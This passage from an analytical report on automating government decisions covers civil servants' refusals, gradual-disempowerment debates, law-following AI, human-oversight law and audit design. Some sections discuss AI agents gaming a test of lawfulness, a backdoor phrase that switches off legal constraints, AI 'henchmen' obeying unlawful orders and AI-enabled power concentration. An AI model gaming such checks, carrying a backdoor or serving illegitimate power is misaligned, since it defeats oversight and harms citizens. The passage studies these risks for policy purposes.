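These conditions can conflict within a single decision. Asylum judges are so inconsistent that they seem to need rules, but courts seldom learn what happens to the people they send home, and one mistake can be fatal. Codifying part of the decision may help. Social Security uses a grid of rules to determine whether a claimant is disabled, based on age, education, past work and remaining abilities, but a judge still decides what those abilities are. Similarly, British immigration tribunals issue "country guidance" decisions, which settle for later cases how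 dangerous a country is for a certain group. The judge still decides whether the applicant belongs to that group and is telling the truth.

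## Civil servants as a check on the state

The case for rules assumes that a government wants its decisions to be lawful and correct. When a government wants something unlawful, officials who reliably follow instructions help it break the law. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax authority, a list of political opponents to investigate. He took it to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to a committee of Congress.

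By refusing, Walters protected people whose tax returns he may never have read. A state that replaced most of its officials with AI could lose this kind of refusal, and might also have less reason to respond to what the public wants.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to seize power. States have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people to pay taxes, fight wars, police the streets and process claims. If a government treats these people badly enough, they can strike, quit or do poor work, so even a ruler who cares nothing for them has a reason to keep them reasonably content. AI that did the same work would remove that reason.

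| Step | What it assumes | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Governments heed people partly because they need their work and taxes | Laws, elections and moral beliefs don't fully explain why governments listen | Some historical evidence, open to dispute |
| AI replaces most of the people who do the state's work | AI is cheaper or better, even in the army and police | Agencies have automated many tasks, but no state has replaced most of its staff |
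| Governments listen less | No other incentive takes the place of the lost one | Conjecture |
| People can't reverse the change | They have lost economic and cultural influence too | Conjecture |

Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The closest historical comparison is states that live off oil. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong wanted the paper to include more evidence of this kind and more concrete scenarios.

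In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He is more convinced by the argument about work, which is that the system now needs "to keep the people around to do the work" but later won't need to.

However, officials are only a small part of the public, and an autocrat can pay soldiers and police well while neglecting everyone else. A government's dependence on its officials protects other people only if the officials share some of those people's interests or values, perhaps because their own parents claim a pension.

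### Critics and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. In these scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people often organise against a technology, sometimes before it has done what they fear. Australia's dispute over aged care gives this objection some support, because the Senate voted to restore the assessors' override about eight months after the department had removed it. But Australia still needs nurses to carry out the assessments, and Kulveit's argument is about governments that no longer need such people.

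Kulveit had already answered a related objection in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). People who hear that AI will reduce workers' economic power often reply that the state will redistribute the money. When told that the state might stop caring, they say that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it, and when told that culture might change too, they look to the economy or the government. Kulveit thinks that each reply is reasonable by itself, but that the same cause weakens all these protections at once. That is a good answer to anyone who expects a single institution to rescue the others, but it doesn't show that people would fail to resist while they still could.

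Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He doesn't see how the people in charge of AI would lose power if it is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend. Presidents and company heads would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks aligned AI might govern better than people do, and that a gradual problem would leave time to respond.

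Kulveit replies that this leaves open whom the AI is aligned to. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, so those systems are more likely to serve these institutions than an ordinary citizen. In an exchange with Davidson, he also argued that formal power can become ceremonial. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes, although the king has little say over it. Another participant objected that English kings did not simply drift into that position, since one was executed and another deposed.

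Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether leaders would keep their power, but Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose theirs. He describes how a few capital owners, executives and officials could end up with most of the power because the state no longer needs anyone else's labour. For someone who depends on a benefit, that may be bad enough even if leaders keep their power.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

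A leader could also use AI to concentrate power quickly. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of the army, the police and the civil service, whose members may refuse. They consider a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny, which they argue loyal AI agents would weaken.

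In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, declared himself chancellor. Many senior civil servants refused to take his orders, and the central bank refused him money. A general strike also shut down much of the country, and Kapp gave up after four days. The officials' refusal contributed to his defeat, but we can't tell whether it would have been enough without the strike.

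An unlawful order is more likely to stay secret when fewer people have to know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that an order needs 200 officials to cooperate, and each has a 2% chance of disclosing it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody discloses it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If software carries out most of the order and only five people have to know, the chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

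Real officials don't decide independently. They watch what their colleagues do, and fear can silence all 200 of them. But replacing them with 200 copies of one AI model would make the decisions even less independent, because the copies would probably all obey or all refuse.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make a similar point about diversity, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. Officials' different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, and lead some officials to question instructions or become whistleblowers. Schmitz and Bryson warn that careless use of AI could make bureaucracies less able to resist extreme policies, even those of a government that came to power legitimately. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has observed a state run by AI.

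Fear of going to prison or losing their reputations also gives human officials a reason to refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the tax authority as one example of what could happen without that fear. AI agents could choose political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision, such as the list that Walters could give to Congress.

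### What codification leaves an official to refuse

Walters could refuse because someone had to ask him, and because the request was plainly about particular people. Suppose a scoring program selects tax returns for investigation, and a political appointee has had it give extra weight to donations to certain causes. The clerk who sends out the letters sees high scores but no list of enemies. If she asks why so many charity donors were selected, her manager can truthfully reply that the software calculated the scores correctly. Staff in New Zealand got much the same answer when they asked about pensioners' winter payments.

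The clerk could still refuse to send the letters, but she would be defying an apparently neutral procedure on a suspicion she can't prove. Her colleagues would have less reason to support her than if she had refused to harass a named opponent. If the software can send the letters itself, her refusal may not even delay them.

The German sociologist Max Weber, quoted by Schmitz and Bryson, thought an ideal official should carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials accept less discretion and, in return, carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. Codification takes this bargain further. A clerk who has never had to decide whether an investigation is justified may not think of that decision as her responsibility.

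Since discretion moves to the people who design the system, they have more opportunity to refuse. A developer asked to change the weights will probably understand the purpose. But there are far fewer developers than clerks, and some work for contractors that want the next contract.

Codification can also protect citizens from political abuse if outsiders can see the formula and its history. A formula that treats everyone alike makes it hard for officials to single out an enemy, and a record of changes would show who had changed the formula to target one.

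No study seems to have measured whether officials who apply scores are less likely to refuse unlawful orders than officials with more discretion. In the recent welfare failures, including Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal, staff gave many warnings but rarely refused openly.

### Officials who obeyed and officials who obstructed

Thirteen years after Kapp's defeat, much of the German civil service stayed in its posts and served Hitler. A law of April 1933 allowed the government to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, and those who remained administered the persecution that followed. Unlike Kapp, Hitler had taken office legally, so officials had no rival government to obey. In the occupied Netherlands, population registers that recorded people's religion helped the Germans find Jews. Because earlier officials had already collected this information for ordinary purposes,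 the occupiers needed less help from anyone who might have objected.

This history shows that human officials are an unreliable check, and a government can make them less reliable by dismissing the ones who object. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the United States has recently cut its expert workforce and reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. Over the same period, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". A government that dismisses officials usually has to find and train others to do their work. AI could make that unnecessary, though these figures don't show that it replaced the people who left.

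Officials have also used their freedom to defeat good policies. The Boston housing staff who reserved favoured projects for white tenants were resisting a lawful attempt at racial integration. An official who refuses to falsify a record and one who stalls a policy because she voted against it both make it harder for the government to act, but only the first has a strong claim to protection. O'Keefe and colleagues write that civil servants in the United States have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but that its exact extent is unclear.

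Schmitz and Bryson want bureaucracies both to carry out what elected legislatures decide and to provide "stewardship", which means preserving the state's long-term ability to act for the public good. They see a trade-off between the two. A slow bureaucracy can be useful when a government is making a serious mistake, but it can also hold up a government that is trying to correct one.

Caputo is more worried about whether elected politicians and courts can understand what expert agencies do. American agencies took three years to change one air-quality number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's ability to protect the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo interprets this and other recent rulings as attempts to clarify who is responsible for government decisions.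 He thinks the Court was right about the problem but that its solution sacrifices expertise. AI could instead help judges, legislators and the public search an agency's huge records and test its reasoning. If that works, AI would strengthen some checks on the state while weakening the one that officials provide.

Courts, elections and the press would still exist in a state with few human officials, and they did more than internal objections to stop several of the welfare failures. But they also rely on officials to carry out rulings, count votes and act as sources for reporters.

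### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the refusal into the AI. They contrast "AI henchmen", which serve their principals even by breaking the law, with law-following AI, which is loyal but refuses unlawful instructions. The law already treats human agents this way, since an employee has no duty to obey an order to commit a crime. AI agents would become "legal actors" with legal duties but not necessarily rights.

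O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a person under the relevant statute, the state may be immune, and the medical staff would have acted on a note they believed was real. Since punishment and compensation would come too late or not at all, O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to use only AI that has been shown to follow the law in such a role.

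O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could make funding conditional on agencies showing, using a specified test, that their AI agents follow the law before deploying them. Language models can interpret ordinary legal language, so nobody would first have to translate the law into code, which earlier scholars assumed would be necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of simply banning AI agents from government, because the state would lose their benefits, might fall behind foreign rivals and may need trusted AI to supervise private systems.

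It is uncertain whether anyone can build such agents reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that designers can't make unlawful conduct technically impossible for them, as they could with a fixed program, because the behaviour of deep-learning systems doesn't reduce to deterministic rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents tend to find ways to satisfy a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. An agent could therefore pass a test of lawfulness without treating the law as a duty.

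O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves ask how anyone could rule out a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the legal constraints. In a government, the person with the most to gain from a backdoor may be the leader those constraints are meant to bind. A leader who wants 200 officials to break the law has to persuade or frighten all of them, but one phrase might work on every copy of an AI model.

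Legal uncertainty is another difficulty for law-following AI. The American president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether requiring AI to follow the law would intrude on that authority. If AI agents had to accept the president's interpretation, they might have to treat a disputed order as lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI, so existing law may not forbid them. For example, a system that reads everybody's public posts is a much larger threat than one official who reads a critic's.

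Even perfect obedience to the law would not replace an official's conscience. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* argues that law is a better standard than morality because it comes from a small number of authoritative sources, is usually more precise and has established ways of settling disputes. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay about the idea, objected that in the 1940s such a system would have handed Jews over to the Nazis because the law required it. In the welfare cases, which are milder, law-following AI would presumably have suspended New Zealand pensioners' winter payments and applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare allowances, since both had legal backing at the time. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that law is an incomplete guide to moral behaviour and think some ethical constraints are probably desirable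 as well.

Anthropic has tried to add such constraints. The constitution for its AI model Claude, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. But *Claude's constitution* applies to the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that wanted an obedient system could ask for a specialised one or buy from another company.

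Constraints like these also give a private company some influence over which orders a government can carry out. An article in Lawfare, an American publication about law and security, questions Anthropic's authority to write a constitution. A political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern, and the article argues that Anthropic's document is not meant to do that. Voters can remove a government that ignores its officials' objections, but they cannot remove a company whose model refuses a lawful order or obeys an unlawful one.

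## Ways to keep people able to overrule the machine

An official can correct a wrong decision only if she can tell it is wrong and has the power to change it. European and Canadian law require some human involvement in automated decisions. The rules cover the reviewer's powers more fully than the time she has to review decisions, and they do little to ensure that there will be skilled reviewers in twenty years.

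### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person consents, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. A government can therefore fully automate a benefit decision by passing a law with suitable safeguards.

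Regulators have specified what a human reviewer must be able to do. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a token gesture doesn't count and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The agency adds that reviewers need enough time, noting that an official who had to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator also asks for manageable workloads.

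The European Commission proposed amending Article 22, but an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the package was still a proposal.

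The EU AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education and public services. *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse any output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires agencies that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support those people. It doesn't mention time for review, and it leaves agencies free to organise their own resources. An agency could therefore give a well-trained official 200 cases a day and claim to comply, though a reasonable caseload is arguably part of the necessary support.

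None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems such as those that assess benefit claims. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy, so organisations now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, not ensure that they understand it. A simple calculation like Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI under the Act.

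The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers rule-based software, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The directive sorts systems into four levels by how much harm a decision could do. In the version adopted in 2023, software alone may decide at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Staff at levels III and IV must also take courses in how the system works, but not in the casework itself.

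| | Competence | Authority to change the decision | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In regulators' guidance | In regulators' guidance | In Spanish and Dutch guidance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Canada, levels III and IV | Training in the system | A human must decide | Not mentioned |

Australia's aged-care delegates might satisfy Canada's rule on paper because they formally decide each person's level, even though the department tells them to adopt the algorithm's answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with the AI Act, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the software has an override button, but finding out whether people press it in the right cases takes an experiment.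 Green wanted this kind of evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm.

### Overrides and second opinions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses practical measures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS turned many of them into a self-assessment tool, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The table covers six measures, some of which go beyond the checklist.

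| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Officers override the system and record why | Studied in working agencies, with mixed results |
| Officers decide some cases without seeing the output | Partly tested; effect on caseworkers' skill unknown |
| Managers plant known errors | In use at airports; only proposed for casework |
| Reviewers rotate through full casework | Only proposed |
| Agencies keep training posts for newcomers | Only proposed |
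| Independent appeals inform the system's designers | In use at US Social Security, without a rigorous trial |

Recording the reason for an override takes a few minutes, and it gives the agency a list of disagreements to search for patterns, while the claimant gets a corrected decision straight away. But a formal power to override may achieve little. Counsellors in Polish employment offices could change the profile an algorithm gave to a jobseeker, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use this power. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Swedish caseworkers did use their power, but left the wrong people to search for work alone. If Australia's government accepts the Ombudsman's recommendation on aged care, it will still have to find out whether delegates overrule the algorithm in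 the right cases.

Officials may also use their authority for their employer's benefit. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the others, and tended to put the company's interests first.

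The EDPS suggests using override frequency as a performance indicator. This seems unwise, because monitoring overrides in Australia gave organisations a reason to keep the number low. The number is also hard to interpret. An audit of a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence found that police followed it in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system was good or that the police had stopped using their own judgment. An agency would learn more by having someone independently redo a random sample of accepted and overridden decisions.

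The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for decisions with serious effects. How the agency combines the two opinions matters a lot. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and each reviewer catches half of its errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct decisions.

| Who can change the decision | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.4% |
| Either of two reviewers | 5.0% |
| Two reviewers, only if both object | 3.8% |

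If either reviewer can change a decision alone, the two catch more errors than one reviewer would but also overturn almost twice as many correct decisions, so the agency pays for two reviewers with no net benefit. Requiring both to object works better here because they rarely object to the same correct decision. These figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, and colleagues who trained together may not.

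### Practice without the machine

A reviewer can record her own decision before the system's answer appears, or decide some cases without ever seeing it. The evidence for this comes partly from radiology. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Some clinics now encourage doctors to form a view before seeing the AI's suggestion.

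The evidence from child protection is less clear, because Allegheny's screeners committed to a judgment before they saw a score, while the teams that benefited from scores in the Colorado trial did not. Committing first probably helps protect people from a machine's mistakes, while also making it harder for them to learn from its scores when those are accurate.

Deciding some cases without the machine also gives reviewers practice. In the invented agency with 50,000 cases, where a human decision costs $40, reviewers could decide a random 2% of cases unaided for $40,000. Each of the 20 reviewers would decide 50 cases, or about one a week. The agency would also get an unbiased comparison between its staff and its software. But nobody has tested whether one case a week is enough to maintain a caseworker's skills.

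Rotation could use the same 1,000 cases. The reviewer would phone the claimant and collect the evidence instead of reading a finished file, then decide the case and later learn how it turned out. The EDPS also recommends rotating staff, but between tasks, so that they don't get too used to one. That wouldn't help if all the tasks involved watching a screen. Eileen Munro's idea of a senior manager who still works with families is closer to what reviewers need. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen without such practice. The EDPS attributes it partly to pilots who relied on automation they didn't fully understand and could not fly the plane properly when it failed.

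These measures only help if the office replaces reviewers who leave. If 20 reviewers stay for ten years on average, two leave every year. If a newcomer takes 18 months to become fully productive, as Social Security's trainees once did, the office needs three trainees at any time. If learning to recognise unusual cases takes five years, it needs ten trainees. Trainees also need ordinary cases to learn from, which are the cases that software handles most cheaply.

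An agency can avoid this expense by hiring people another agency has trained, but if every agency does this, the supply of trained people will run out. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require anyone to train their successors in casework. The EDPS tells agencies to list the skills they look for in candidates, but its checklist has no item on training posts.

### Planted errors

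Airports already test screeners' attention with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught it. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep people alert when real threats are rare and give them the feedback they need to improve. It also cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training were less prone to automation bias.

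A benefits agency could do the same with invented claimants or altered copies of closed cases. If each file took two hours to prepare, 100 files would take one person about five weeks. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 errors, the agency could be fairly confident that their true catch rate for errors of that kind was between 50% and 70%. It would need to keep the test files out of the payment system. It would also need to use the results to train reviewers rather than to punish people, because reviewers who expect punishment for a missed error will start rejecting anything doubtful.

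Testers can only plant kinds of errors they have thought of. Before 2026, a tester at New Zealand's ministry could have planted a form with the wrong income, but would probably not have thought of a pensioner who loses her winter heating payment because of a gap in the law. Planted errors are therefore a good test of attention, but a weaker test of whether staff would recognise something new. A made-up routine file may also look different from a real one, so reviewers could learn to spot the tests.

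### Appeals that reach the designers

An appeal brings in the person who knows the facts best. Ada can tell a tribunal about the electricity company even if no official ever asked. The tribunal can correct her decision, but other claimants benefit only if somebody tells the system's designers why it was wrong. Robodebt lacked this feedback, and the department kept using income averaging even though the appeals tribunal kept rejecting it. US Social Security, by contrast, categorized the reasons for sending cases back and used them to find unclear policies. This mainly takes staff time to write and categorize the reasons.

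The EDPS recommends using feedback from affected people to retrain or update systems. Designers should do this carefully, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. If confident, well-educated claimants bring most of the appeals, a model trained on the results may get better only at deciding their cases.

Appeal bodies also need to understand the software. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) count at least 55 automated systems that British government has used, many of them poorly understood. They propose that agencies assess a system's likely effects before they buy it or finish designing it. They would also make algorithm audits part of the "duty of candour", which obliges the government to give courts the relevant facts when someone challenges a decision. Nobody has tested either proposal in Britain. Canada's directive already requires departments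 to keep the right to test commercial software and to let outsiders audit it. Houston's school district lacked that right when teachers questioned their scores.

### How many cases to audit

An audit can find errors that neither staff nor claimants have reported. To find a certain kind of error, an auditor has to draw an affected case and recognise what is wrong with it. If the error affects a share p of cases and the auditor recognises it with probability h, each randomly drawn case has a chance p·h of exposing it. The chance that n cases all fail to expose it is (1 − p·h)ⁿ. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the agency needs:

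n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p·h) ≈ 3 / (p·h)

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small.

| Share of cases affected | Auditors always recognise it | Half the time | One time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 120 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

Audits cost more when auditors lose expertise. If auditing a case costs $40, finding an error that affects 1% of decisions costs $12,000 with auditors who always recognise it and $60,000 with auditors who recognise it one time in five. If no auditor can recognise the error, auditing more cases will not find it.

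The formula also assumes that recognition varies from case to case. Suppose instead that only half the auditors know the relevant rule, and the agency gives the whole audit to one person. She has a 50% chance of never recognizing the error, even if she reads 10,000 files. The agency should therefore divide the sample among several people, preferably with different backgrounds.

One discovered error may also look like a one-off. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three errors, so that someone might notice a pattern, the agency needs about 6.3/(p·h) cases, roughly twice as many as for the same chance of finding at least one.

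The size of the sample matters more than its share of the total. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. For an agency with 50,000 decisions, that means 5,000 cases, which is enough to detect an error that affects 1% of them. A small office with 500 decisions would check only 50, with about a 40% chance of including any of the five affected decisions.

Sampling the right group can greatly reduce the number of cases auditors need to check. Suppose claimants who have moved from abroad make up 1% of all claimants, and a fault affects a fifth of them. Even auditors who caught every error would need a random sample of about 1,500 cases to find the fault, but only about 15 if they sampled from that group alone. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups and more frequent checks where the risk is high. It also warns that auditors usually find an error only after the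 decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no help unless the agency looks for similar cases.

### AI that checks AI

A second AI system could check every decision instead of a sample. It could compare each decision with the documents, redo the arithmetic and look for contradictions, as Social Security's Insight software does with judges' drafts. In the invented agency, the first system gets 2,500 of the 50,000 decisions wrong. Suppose the second system flags 80% of those errors and 2% of the correct decisions. People would then review 2,950 cases instead of 50,000, and about two-thirds of the flagged decisions would be wrong. If they resolved every flag correctly, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%.

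That result depends on the second system being able to detect the errors. Suppose 40% of the errors occur because the file lacks a decisive fact, and both systems read the same file. The second system misses all of these and 20% of the rest, so the final error rate is 2.6%. Adding a third and a fourth system would still leave the 1,000 errors caused by missing facts. Systems can also share a mistake because they come from the same model, learned from the same past decisions or follow the same wrong reading of the law. Two programs that followed their instructions without error would have approved Robodebt's averaging if those instructions treated it as lawful.

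Different models may help with some of these errors, and different information will help with others. A checker that can phone Ada, or ask her to confirm a summary of her case, may learn about the electricity company. The agency should also have people investigate a random sample of the cases that both systems agree on, because shared errors will be among them. It can use the audit formula to choose the sample size.

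If the systems disagree about a fact or a calculation, better evidence will often settle the matter, and a third AI may be able to find it. But they may disagree about whether a mother's fear of losing her electricity is a good enough reason to miss an interview. That question is about what the law should demand of people, and an official or a court has to take responsibility for the answer. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management, but senior managers may know less about such cases than their staff do. A panel that includes experienced caseworkers would be better, although if people see only disputed cases, newcomers will never learn what an ordinary one looks like.

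If reviewers start using AI themselves, outsiders might no longer be able to tell whether a public body has a human check at all. The EDPS discusses a proposal to make organisations disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI and, if so, on what data and methods.

### AI agents in public bodies

Most of these measures assume there is a single decision to review. Before reaching one, an AI agent may take 20 steps, such as choosing which records to open or what to ask an employer. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of cases will contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who sees only the final draft can't tell which records the agent never opened.

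*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether public bodies could oversee AI agents, using interviews with six officials at six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate data protection or security units usually had to approve a digital project when it began or when its designers changed it, and could veto it. Officials generally did not treat oversight as continuing after approval. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to these units, to avoid a long dispute.

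Approval of this kind suits software that does the same thing every day, but an agent may take different steps in every case. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents must do much of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. They want tools that show an agent's actions in terms a caseworker understands, and that still work when part of the process happens on paper or in an old database. But their interviewees said that staff outside digital units generally had few digital skills and already heavy workloads. Many of those staff would see supervising imperfect software as another burden.

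The study supports a warning more than a solution. Six officials, recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, can't represent German government. The researchers did not test an agent or any of their proposed tools, and they recognise that working with an agent may influence the judgment of the staff supposed to oversee it.

Some of the measures above would carry over to agents. An agency could plant a misleading document in a test case and see whether the agent or its supervisor notices. It could also audit whole sequences of actions, although this would require records and raise the cost of each case. The AI Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many benefit disputes. Under Robodebt, for example, people were asked about income from five years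 earlier.

The power to stop an agent also depends on having people who can take over. The EDPS recommends that staff be able to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. An official will hesitate to do that if thousands of claimants would go unpaid the next morning. Denmark took almost two years to rebuild its debt-collection staff after it switched off the software, and a government can wait longer for unpaid taxes than claimants can wait for rent money.
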